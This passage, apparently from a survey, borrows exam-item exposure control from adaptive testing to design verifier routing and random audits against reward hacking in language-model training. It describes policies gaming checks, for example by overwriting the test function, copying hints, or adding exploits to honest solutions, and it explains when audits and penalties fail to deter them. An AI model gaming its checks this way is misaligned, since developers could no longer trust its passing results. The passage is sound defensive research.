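3. If the rule selects a question for more than 20% of test-takers, set its probability to the cap divided by the selection rate. A question selected for 80% of test-takers gets 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the exam administers it a quarter of the times it is selected. Every other question keeps a probability of 1.
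4. Simulate the exams again with these probabilities, and adjust them.
5. Repeat until the exposure rates settle at or below the cap.

The repetition is necessary because blocking one question makes the rule select the next best more often. Suppose the rule selects question A for 80% of test-takers and question B for another 10%, and always selects B next when A is blocked. Once the exam gives A to only 20%, the remaining 60% move on to B, so B's selection rate rises from 10% to 70%. In the next round, the probability of giving B once it is selected has to fall from 1 to 0.29 to keep B at 20% as well.

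During a real exam, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each question it selects. If the number is no higher than the question's probability, the test-taker gets the question. Otherwise the computer removes it from that person's exam and considers the next-best question.

The main drawback is that the probabilities fit only the question pool and population used in the simulation. If the designer adds or removes questions, or if the range of abilities changes much, the designer has to run the simulations again. Georgiadou and colleagues cite a study of a related method in which removing even one question made the old values inappropriate.

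### When a low overall rate hides a high one

The basic method limits how often a question is used across all test-takers, but not within each ability level. If a very hard question goes to everyone in the top 5% of ability and to nobody else, its overall exposure rate is 5%, far below the 20% cap. Yet every candidate in that group is certain to get it, and could learn it from one friend of similar ability who has already taken the test.

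Stocking and Lewis solved this problem in 1995 by giving each question a separate probability at each ability level. With a 20% cap at every level, at most a fifth of the top group sees the hard question. The designer can also vary the cap by level.

This protection reduces precision. Georgiadou and colleagues describe a comparison of five methods in which Stocking and Lewis's conditional version held exposure closest to the target and produced the least overlap. But it also measured ability less precisely, particularly for very weak and very strong test-takers, probably because few questions suit people at the extremes, so a blocked question has no good substitute.

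A test-taker's true ability is also unknown in a real exam. The designer calculates the probabilities using simulated test-takers whose ability is known, but the real exam applies them using an estimate of ability, which is poor after only a few questions. Stocking and Lewis later found that this mismatch made it impossible to meet different targets at different ability levels. Calculating the probabilities from estimated ability instead solved only part of the problem.

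### Deciding which questions are eligible before the exam

*Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* (van der Linden and Veldkamp, 2002) presents a method that avoids the preliminary simulations. Before each exam, the method randomly determines which questions the test-taker may get, and the usual selection rule then chooses among them.

The method updates each question's chance of being eligible after every exam. When the remaining pool can always supply a complete exam, which is the normal case, their formula simplifies to

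new chance = cap × (exams where the question was eligible ÷ exams where it appeared)

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the cap is 25%, and a question has been eligible for 1,000 test-takers and has appeared in 700 exams. Its new chance is 0.25 × 1,000 ÷ 700, or 36%. Since 70% of test-takers get the question when it is eligible, about 25% will get it from now on. If the question later becomes less popular, its chance rises again without any action from the designer. The method can also give less weight to older exams, so that the rates depend mainly on, say, the last 1,000 test-takers.

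Van der Linden and Veldkamp simulated a 50-question version of the Law School Admission Test with a pool of 753 questions. Without control, 38 of the standalone questions and shared reading passages exceeded the 25% cap, and their average exposure rate was 70%. With the method, none exceeded the cap by more than one percentage point, and the loss of precision was negligible. After 1,000 simulated test-takers, nearly all rates were within one percentage point of their final values. The method can also apply a separate cap at each ability level. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Choi, 2020) adapts that version to account for uncertainty in ability estimates and makes the corrections take effect faster.

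### Choosing at random among the best few

Randomesque selection, which Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989, is simpler. At each step, the computer finds the most informative questions, perhaps the best six, and picks one at random. This requires no simulations or records of earlier exams, but it doesn't guarantee any particular cap on how often a question appears. In studies that Georgiadou and colleagues review, choosing among six questions controlled exposure well with little loss of precision, while choosing among three was ineffective.

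None of these methods necessarily uses the whole pool. Leroux, Lopez and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*, found that randomesque selection, Sympson–Hetter and no control each used about 52% or less of a large pool, and 80% or less of a small one. A fourth method used almost all the questions in both pools with similar precision. It belongs to a family of methods that combine a cap with random choice and give chance the most weight early in the exam. Random choice loses little precision at that stage because the ability estimate is still too rough to show reliably which question is most informative.

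Unused questions make organised theft easier, as the example with 125 active questions showed. *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) found that maximum-information selection with Sympson–Hetter was the most vulnerable of the three methods tested, perhaps because it leaves questions unused. The damage was worst when the thieves took the exam soon after a pool came into use.

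The studies disagree about how much exposure control reduces precision. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003) found a clear trade-off between exposure control and precision across five methods. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009) found that three methods, including Sympson–Hetter and random ineligibility, differed only in the third decimal place in both overlap and measurement error. That study compared the methods with one another, so it doesn't show how much precision any of them loses relative to no control. The loss of precision probably depends mostly on the item pool. The law school pool had good substitutes for its 38 overused items, and a cap per ability level requires substitutes at every level.

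### Where checks differ from exam questions

A router can hide a gap in the same way as an exam with a single overall cap. Suppose it sends 20% of all answers to the strong check but never sends short lookup tables, which make up 2% of answers. The strong check then runs on 20.4% of the other answers, and the overall rate is still 20%. A designer who monitors only the overall rate can't tell that the lookup tables never get the strong check.

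But a router mainly needs a minimum rate for running its strong check, whereas an exam needs a maximum rate for using each question. An exam question does damage when too many people get it. One that nobody gets wastes money and pushes exposure onto the others, but it doesn't give anyone a false score, because every test-taker answers another question instead. When a cascade accepts an answer early, nothing replaces the strong check, and a wrong answer can earn the full reward. Copying the exam rule would make matters worse. If a router would otherwise run the strong check on 80% of some suspicious type of answer, a 20% cap would cancel three-quarters of those checks.

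Keeping the checks secret protects a router much less than keeping questions secret protects an exam. Someone cheating on the GRE has to know what a question says, but a policy can learn an exploit from the reward alone, without finding out which check ran. A policy also gets far more attempts. At 8,192 answers per step, a run of 1,000 steps produces 8.2 million answers, about 80 times the number of people who took the GRE by computer in 1994. An exploit that appears in one answer in 10,000 would come up about 800 times, even if training never made it more common. Training can also spread a rewarded exploit to other prompts by itself, while test-takers have to pass questions on deliberately.

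Some checks also stay reliable under heavy use. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however often it has run before, whereas an exam question stops measuring ability once test-takers have memorised it. Visible tests and judging models are more like exam questions, because a policy can learn to pass them without doing the task.

### What carries over to routers

The most useful idea is conditional control, but with a minimum rate of strong checks for each type of answer instead of a maximum. If the minimum is 10% and the router sends only 2% of short programs to the strong check, the system can make up the difference by running that check on about 8% of the short programs the router would have accepted. But an exam estimates ability as a single number, which it updates as it goes, and exploits have no equivalent scale. The designer can set a minimum only for types the system can recognise,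 such as short programs, and a new exploit may look like an ordinary member of one of them, so Stocking and Lewis's trouble with estimated ability would probably be worse here.

The arithmetic of a fixed average also applies to verification checks. If the budget covers strong checks on 20% of answers, the minimum rate of strong checks for every type of answer can't exceed 20%. A minimum of 5% uses a quarter of the budget and leaves the router only three-quarters to direct. A designer who wants both strong protection for every type and highly targeted checks needs a budget for more checks.

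Random ineligibility suggests a way to keep such a minimum up to date. Sympson–Hetter probabilities come from simulations of a fixed population, but a policy changes at every training step. A rule that counts recent strong checks for each type and adjusts after each batch would suit training better, particularly if it gave less weight to old answers. A single training step produces eight times as many answers as random ineligibility needed to settle in the law school simulation, which is encouraging. However, the simulated test-takers did not adapt to the rule, as a policy would.

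An upper limit on how often each judge is used could still help when the judge models are of similar quality. Suppose the system picks one of four judges at random, as randomesque selection does, and an exploit works on only one of them. The exploit is then rewarded a quarter of the time, so honest work earns more reward wherever the policy solves more than a quarter of its problems. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, models did not learn to exploit an error that was rewarded half the time. As with any router, the same judge should score all the answers in a group. The benefit disappears if all four judges share the weakness.

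Nobody appears to have applied Sympson–Hetter, conditional caps or random ineligibility to verifiers. The closest existing method is Kiyani and colleagues' random audit, whose minimum rate covers every type of exploit, including types no designer has thought of. But a low rate produces little evidence about a rare exploit. With 1% audits, the 800 answers in the example above would get about eight strong checks in the whole run.

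## How far can random audits close the openings that routing leaves?

Random audits cost money, but Moya and colleagues prove that a designer can't, in general, find the accepted errors in the data that training already produces. They then work out what audits add. They study a simplified form of training, in which the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward and a fixed check never rejects a correct answer. They call every accepted wrong answer a hack, so the term includes ordinary bugs that pass the check.

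### When hacks take over the accepted answers

Let a be the share of answers that the check accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, let v_C, v_H and v_R be the directions in which a change to the policy's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Moya and colleagues show that the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

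growth of ln(hacks ÷ correct) = a(1 − a) × [(v_H − v_C)·(v_C − v_R) + h‖v_H − v_C‖²]

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Its first term, leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second term, hack bias, is never negative, and it grows as hacks make up more of what the check accepts, so an increase in hacking can lead to further increases.

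In the simplest case, a single prompt has one answer of each kind and each answer has its own parameter. The growth rate is then (1 − a) × (probability of the hack − probability of the correct answer). The hacked share grows if the policy writes the hack more often than the correct answer, say 30% of the time against 20%, and shrinks if those figures are reversed.

Real policies share parameters between answers, so the outcome depends on more than which answer is ahead. Moya and colleagues ran simulations in which the check initially accepted two-thirds of answers. Correctness rose throughout when hacks began as 10% of the accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as half. In further simulations that began at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers prevented the fall.

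### Why more verdicts from the same check don't help

Two training runs could have the same starting policy, prompts, check and random numbers, even if every accepted answer is correct in the first run and some are hacks in the second. The policy would write the same first answer in both runs, the check would give it the same verdict, and the algorithm would make the same update. Every later step would match for the same reason, so the logs would be identical. An alarm based only on the logs would therefore go off equally often in both runs, and its detection rate would be no higher than its false alarm rate.

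Even when we know that some accepted answers are hacks, no rule that uses only the logs can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. The logs would be the same if all the accepted answers that are correct were hacks and all the hacks were correct. For any given accepted answer, a monitor must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of these two cases. An update that makes hacks rarer in one case makes correct answers rarer in the other. The common penalty for moving far from the starting policy has the same problem, because it limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

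These are worst-case results for a designer who knows only the check's verdicts. A designer who also knows that an honest solution never replaces the test function can rule out many labellings, and a monitor built on that knowledge may work well. A router's strong checks also add information, but only about the answers it escalates.

### A correction built from audits

Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change to the policy would make hacks more likely. They remove the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, then subtract the rest from each training step. Because this correction doesn't alter the acceptance rate, and every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, any fall in hacks it causes comes with an equal rise in correct answers.

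The guarantee requires audits that cover every hack the policy writes, accurate labels, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards hacking for as long as training lasts. If λ is the size of the correction, κ a lower bound on how well it works, and D the greatest pressure towards hacking, the hacked share at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) × initial share + [D ÷ (4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκt))

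The initial share dies away, but the second part remains. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, the bound settles at 5%.

To test the correction, they trained a language model to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The check covered only the last pair of the twelve-digit result. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and the wrong digits before it, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

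| Training | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | 69.5% | 30.5% | |
| GRPO, no audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| Correction, every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| Correction, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept nearly all the benefit, but this was an easy setting for audits. The model had only half a billion parameters, the audit labels were perfect, and each run used 320 answers. The main exploit was also the same on every prompt and already common at the start, so a few dozen audits were bound to find it.

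Removing the part that affects acceptance mattered less than expected from the theory. With full auditing, it raised correctness to 85.0% after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler correction, but the simpler correction ended slightly higher, at 98.4%.

The method did badly in a harder test, when Li and colleagues tried it on the Countdown-Code puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model. The original version wrecked the policy in a single step. With an adapted version, hacks rose from about a quarter of answers to 65%, compared with 15% for the simpler correction. This was one run of a modified method, but it exposes a weakness in the design. The hack keeps its full reward, so the correction has to work against that reward at every step. The alternative is to lower the reward of the hacks that audits catch.

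### How many audits make hacking unprofitable

A penalty reduces the amount of checking needed before honest work pays more than an exploit. Suppose a hack earns 1 if it escapes and −L if an audit catches it. With audit probability p, it earns 1 − p(1 + L) on average. An honest attempt earns s on average, its chance of success, so hacking pays less when

p > (1 − s) ÷ (1 + L)

For a problem that the policy solves 30% of the time, scoring caught hacks −4 instead of 0 lowers the required audit rate from 70% to 14%.

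This formula assumes that a policy either hacks or works honestly. Some exploits can accompany an honest attempt, as when a program contains a real solution and also replaces the test function. If the solution is correct, it passes the audit and the exploit doesn't reduce the reward. If the solution is wrong, it would certainly have scored 0 without the exploit, but now it may earn the reward or be penalized. Adding the exploit therefore raises the expected reward unless p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + L), however good the policy is.

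| Score for a caught hack | Policy solves 30% | Policy solves 90% | Exploit added to an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| −1 | 35% | 5% | 50% |
| −4 | 14% | 2% | 20% |
| −9 | 7% | 1% | 10% |

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide evidence for the basic comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems and penalised programs that a simulated monitor flagged. The monitor's verdicts were correct except on a random 10% of programs. A hack then earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and they report that training favoured the behaviour with the higher average reward. Monitors that erred at random, even on 30% of programs, suppressed hacking at least as well as realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random mistakes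 gave the policy no pattern to learn, and choosing audits at random has the same advantage.

Li and colleagues used the same programming environment, and their results fit the last column of the table better. On a scale where a failure scores 0 and a pass scores 1, a caught hack scored −1. Their policies solved roughly 30% to 40% of the problems, so the required audit rate under the first formula is 30% to 35%. They audited a third of the passing programs at random, yet hacking persisted. At the end of those runs, at least 95% of the correct programs also replaced the test function. The policies were therefore adding the exploit to honest solutions, and deterring that requires an audit rate of 50%.

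The top row fits too. When they audited every passing program but gave caught hacks the same score as ordinary failures, hacks still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of programs at the end of three runs. Under that scoring, adding the exploit neither raises nor lowers a program's score. With the −1 score, full auditing eliminated hacks in all three runs.

### What the economics of inspection assumes

Economists have studied the same trade-off between inspections and penalties. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats an offence as a gamble whose expected payoff depends on the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Inspections use up resources, while a fine only transfers money, so in this model it is better to inspect less and fine more heavily. Likewise, raising the penalty in the table from 0 to 9 cuts the audits needed by a factor of ten.

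In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend asks when an investor should pay to check a borrower's report on a project. If the investor can't choose at random which reports to check, the best contract resembles a loan, and the investor checks only when the borrower reports too little to repay it. Reports of failure are worth checking because borrowers gain by faking them. Townsend adds that random checks can be even cheaper. A model in training gains from a false pass, so audits for reward hacking should check passing answers.

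Both theories concern people who know the odds and use them to decide what to do before any inspection. A policy under gradient training learns about a penalty only when an audit catches one of its hacks. Suppose the system audits 1% of answers, and a hack scores +1 if it goes uncaught and −200 if it is caught. Hacking earns −1.01 on average, so a person who knew the odds would not try it. But there is a 61% chance that audits catch none of the first 50 hacks, in which case training reinforces all of them.

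Li and colleagues saw a heavy penalty fail in roughly this way. They audited 10% of the passing programs, starting with the problems where the fewest had passed, and scored a caught hack at −4. Hacks fell to 2% of programs after about 20 steps but were back at 10% after 40, and reached 45% within another ten steps when the run was continued. With that penalty, deterring an exploit added to honest work would have required auditing 20% of passing programs.

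### A reward that is correct on average

A designer can also choose the penalty so that the average reward equals the strong check's verdict. Let w be the cheap check's score and g the strong check's score, and let A be 1 if the system audits the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

w + (A ÷ p) × (g − w)

A equals 1 with probability p, so A ÷ p averages 1 and the expression averages g. If the two checks agree, the answer earns their shared score. For a hack, w = 1 and g = 0. With p = 0.1, the hack earns 1 nine times in ten and −9 one time in ten, for an average of 0.

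The difficulty is the variance, which is

(g − w)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

The variance is 9 for the hack, which gives a standard deviation of 3, compared with a reward of 1 for an honest success. The average over 100 hacks still has a standard deviation of 0.3.

If the system clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the −9 penalty becomes −1 and the hack earns 0.8 on average. Many systems also shrink any update that exceeds a set size, which weakens the rare updates that contain a −9 more than the frequent ones that reward hacks.

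Group normalisation also breaks it. Without audits, in a group of four hacks and four ordinary failures, each hack gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If an audit catches one hack and its reward becomes −9, the standard deviation of the rewards rises to 3.15, and the caught hack's advantage is −2.62, close to the lowest possible in a group of eight. The other three hacks get +0.56 each, more than the failures' +0.24. Averaged over every possible outcome of 10% audits, a hack has an advantage of +0.56, although its average reward is the same as a failure's. Without the division by the standard deviation, its average advantage would be exactly zero.

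Li and colleagues tested rewards of this kind on Countdown-Code, auditing 28% of passing answers. When they aimed for an average reward equal to the score of an ordinary failure, and didn't divide by the standard deviation, 15% of answers were still hacks at the end of training. Aiming as far below failure as a pass is above it reduced this to 0.8%, but dividing by the standard deviation again raised it to 19%. Each figure comes from a single run.

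Auditing whole groups has a different problem with normalisation. If every passing answer in a group is a hack, the penalty only reverses the signs of the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. A score of −4 therefore deters no better than −1, and random audits of whole groups must cover more than half of the groups to deter hacking. In programming runs with a 40% audit rate and a score of −4, whole-group audits failed in both runs. Audits of individual programs suppressed hacking in one run and left 14% in the other.

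Noise also reduced accuracy. On new Countdown-Code problems, policies trained with the unbiased reward scored 6 to 12 points lower than policies trained with the rule that audits groups with the fewest passes first, though both had almost eliminated hacks. A policy trained with full audits, which have no sampling noise, scored within about two points of the policies trained with that rule. The loss therefore came from the randomness of the correction, not from the full-audit reward it estimates.

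### Uniform or targeted audits

Targeting can reduce this noise and still give the correct average if the system divides each audit result by that answer's audit probability. Suppose 10% of accepted answers look suspicious, and 25% of those are hacks, compared with 1% of the rest. The budget covers auditing 10% of all accepted answers. The variance is lowest when the audit probability is proportional to the square root of the hack rate, as in the middle row of this table.

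| Plan | Suspicious answers audited | Other answers audited | Hacks caught per 10,000 accepted answers | Average variance per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 34 of 340 | 0.31 |
| Tilted | 36% | 7% | 96 of 340 | 0.16 |
| Suspicious only | 100% | 0% | 250 of 340 | Average is wrong |

The tilted plan catches nearly three times as many hacks as uniform audits and halves the variance. Auditing only suspicious answers catches the most hacks at first, but the 90 hacks that look ordinary keep their full reward, so the policy can move towards hacks like them, as it can with a router. No weighting can fix this, because an answer that the system never audits always earns w. Moya and colleagues exclude such answers from their guarantee for the same reason.

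A router can keep the correct average if every accepted answer has some chance of an audit. Answers it always escalates have an audit probability of 1, and random audits cover the rest. Kiyani and colleagues use the same random checks to set thresholds, but here the results change the reward.

Li and colleagues' main rule has no such minimum, because it starts with the problems where the fewest programs passed and stops when the budget runs out. With a sufficient penalty, the rule worked because hacking collapsed within about ten steps, before it could spread to problems where many programs passed. In two runs, auditing a fifth of passing programs was enough to achieve this.

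On Countdown-Code, they also tested a tilted plan with a 10% minimum, which gave problems with fewer passing answers a higher audit probability and adjusted the weights to match. Hacks fell to 0.3% of answers, and accuracy on new problems was 6.8 points higher than with uniform audits of groups at the same budget. This is the most encouraging result for combining a router with random audits, though it comes from one run. Choosing the probabilities also required strong checks on 5,250 answers beforehand, more than three times the 1,498 used in training.

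A designer can test an audit plan before training begins. Li and colleagues simulated each plan on the starting policy's answers to about 1,000 prompts and calculated whether hacks would receive a positive or negative advantage overall. The sign correctly predicted whether hacking would persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded a prediction in advance. The size of the advantage was less useful. A rule that chose audits to make the advantage as negative as possible left more hacks than the simpler rule.

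### Errors in the audits themselves

If the strong check passes a share f of hacks, the audit probability has to exceed

(1 − s) ÷ [(1 + L) × (1 − f)]

With s = 0.3 and L = 4, an f of 2% hardly changes the 14% threshold. But if one type of hack passes the strong check 90% of the time, the threshold for that hack rises to 140%, so even auditing every answer would not deter it. Audits then push the policy away from the hacks they catch and towards the ones they miss. Li and colleagues' runs couldn't show this effect because their strong check was reliable.

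Measuring f once is not enough. Gupta and Joshi warn that error rates from a fixed set of answers may understate how often a policy finds answers that exploit the check, although nobody has measured the difference directly in reinforcement learning. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, argues that a correction made once stops holding after the next round of training, because training moves the policy towards the region where the verifier is wrong.

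### How long a rare exploit can survive

If a share e of answers uses an exploit and the system audits each answer with probability p, the chance of auditing at least one exploit in n answers is

1 − (1 − ep)ⁿ

If an exploit appears in a fraction e of answers and a random fraction p of all answers is audited, it takes about 3 ÷ (ep) answers to have a 95% chance of auditing at least one that contains the exploit. For an exploit that appears in one answer in 10,000, a 1% audit rate takes about 3 million answers, or 366 training steps at 8,192 answers each. A 10% audit rate takes 37 steps.

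If each answer is audited with probability p, an average of (1 − p) ÷ p uses of an exploit go unaudited before the first one is audited, however rare the exploit is. That average is 99 with 1% audits and 9 with 10%. If the rewards from those unaudited uses make the exploit more common, audits find it sooner, but by then the policy uses it more often. The first catch may help the designer more than the training algorithm, because one penalty changes the policy only slightly, while a designer who reads the answer can repair the check that missed the exploit for all later answers.

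Even if 300 random audits find no hacks, the true rate could be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which is about 80 hacks per step at this scale.

Some hacks come from the examples that a model imitates before reinforcement learning, and a designer can audit those examples once. *Countdown-Code* removed every hacking example from this data, and hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. When it instead left the examples in and penalised hacks during reinforcement learning, the true reward recovered and kept improving. Filtering the examples can't catch exploits that the policy discovers later.

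### Held-out and rotated checks

Strong verdicts can also measure the policy without changing its reward. *No Free Checker* recommends giving the answers that passed the training verifier to a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against, and reporting the share that the panel rejects. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of training with lists of grading criteria, makes a similar comparison every 20 steps. It grades the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family, and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied.

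Such measurements can catch damage early enough to act on it. In the medical experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained with a weak judge reached its best score on a separate benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. A policy trained with a strong judge kept improving until training ended. A designer with a held-out check could have stopped the first run at step 200. But using a check to decide when to stop, or which version of the policy to keep, puts some selection pressure on the policy, so the check stays independent only if the designer uses it sparingly.

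A check kept out of training can still miss the same errors as the checks used in training. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, compares visible tests with held-out ones. In three cases, an agent's shortcut passed both sets because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. Random audits with those held-out tests would have marked the shortcuts as correct.

Rotation changes the checks that set the reward, so an exploit stops earning reward when the check it fools is rotated out. Egashira and colleagues tested a simple version, with an exact check on only some training steps, and found that the share of exact steps needed depends on the exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a more adaptive version that searches the policy's answers for new hacking behaviours during training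 and adds penalties for them to the reward model's score. In counselling and creative writing, Dynalize allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone.

Retraining the reward model on the same behaviours did not prevent hacking. The new model was 78.6% accurate on the standard test set, compared with 78.5% for the old one, so average accuracy did not indicate whether a policy in training could hack the new model. Like random audits, Dynalize can penalise a behaviour only after the policy has produced it.
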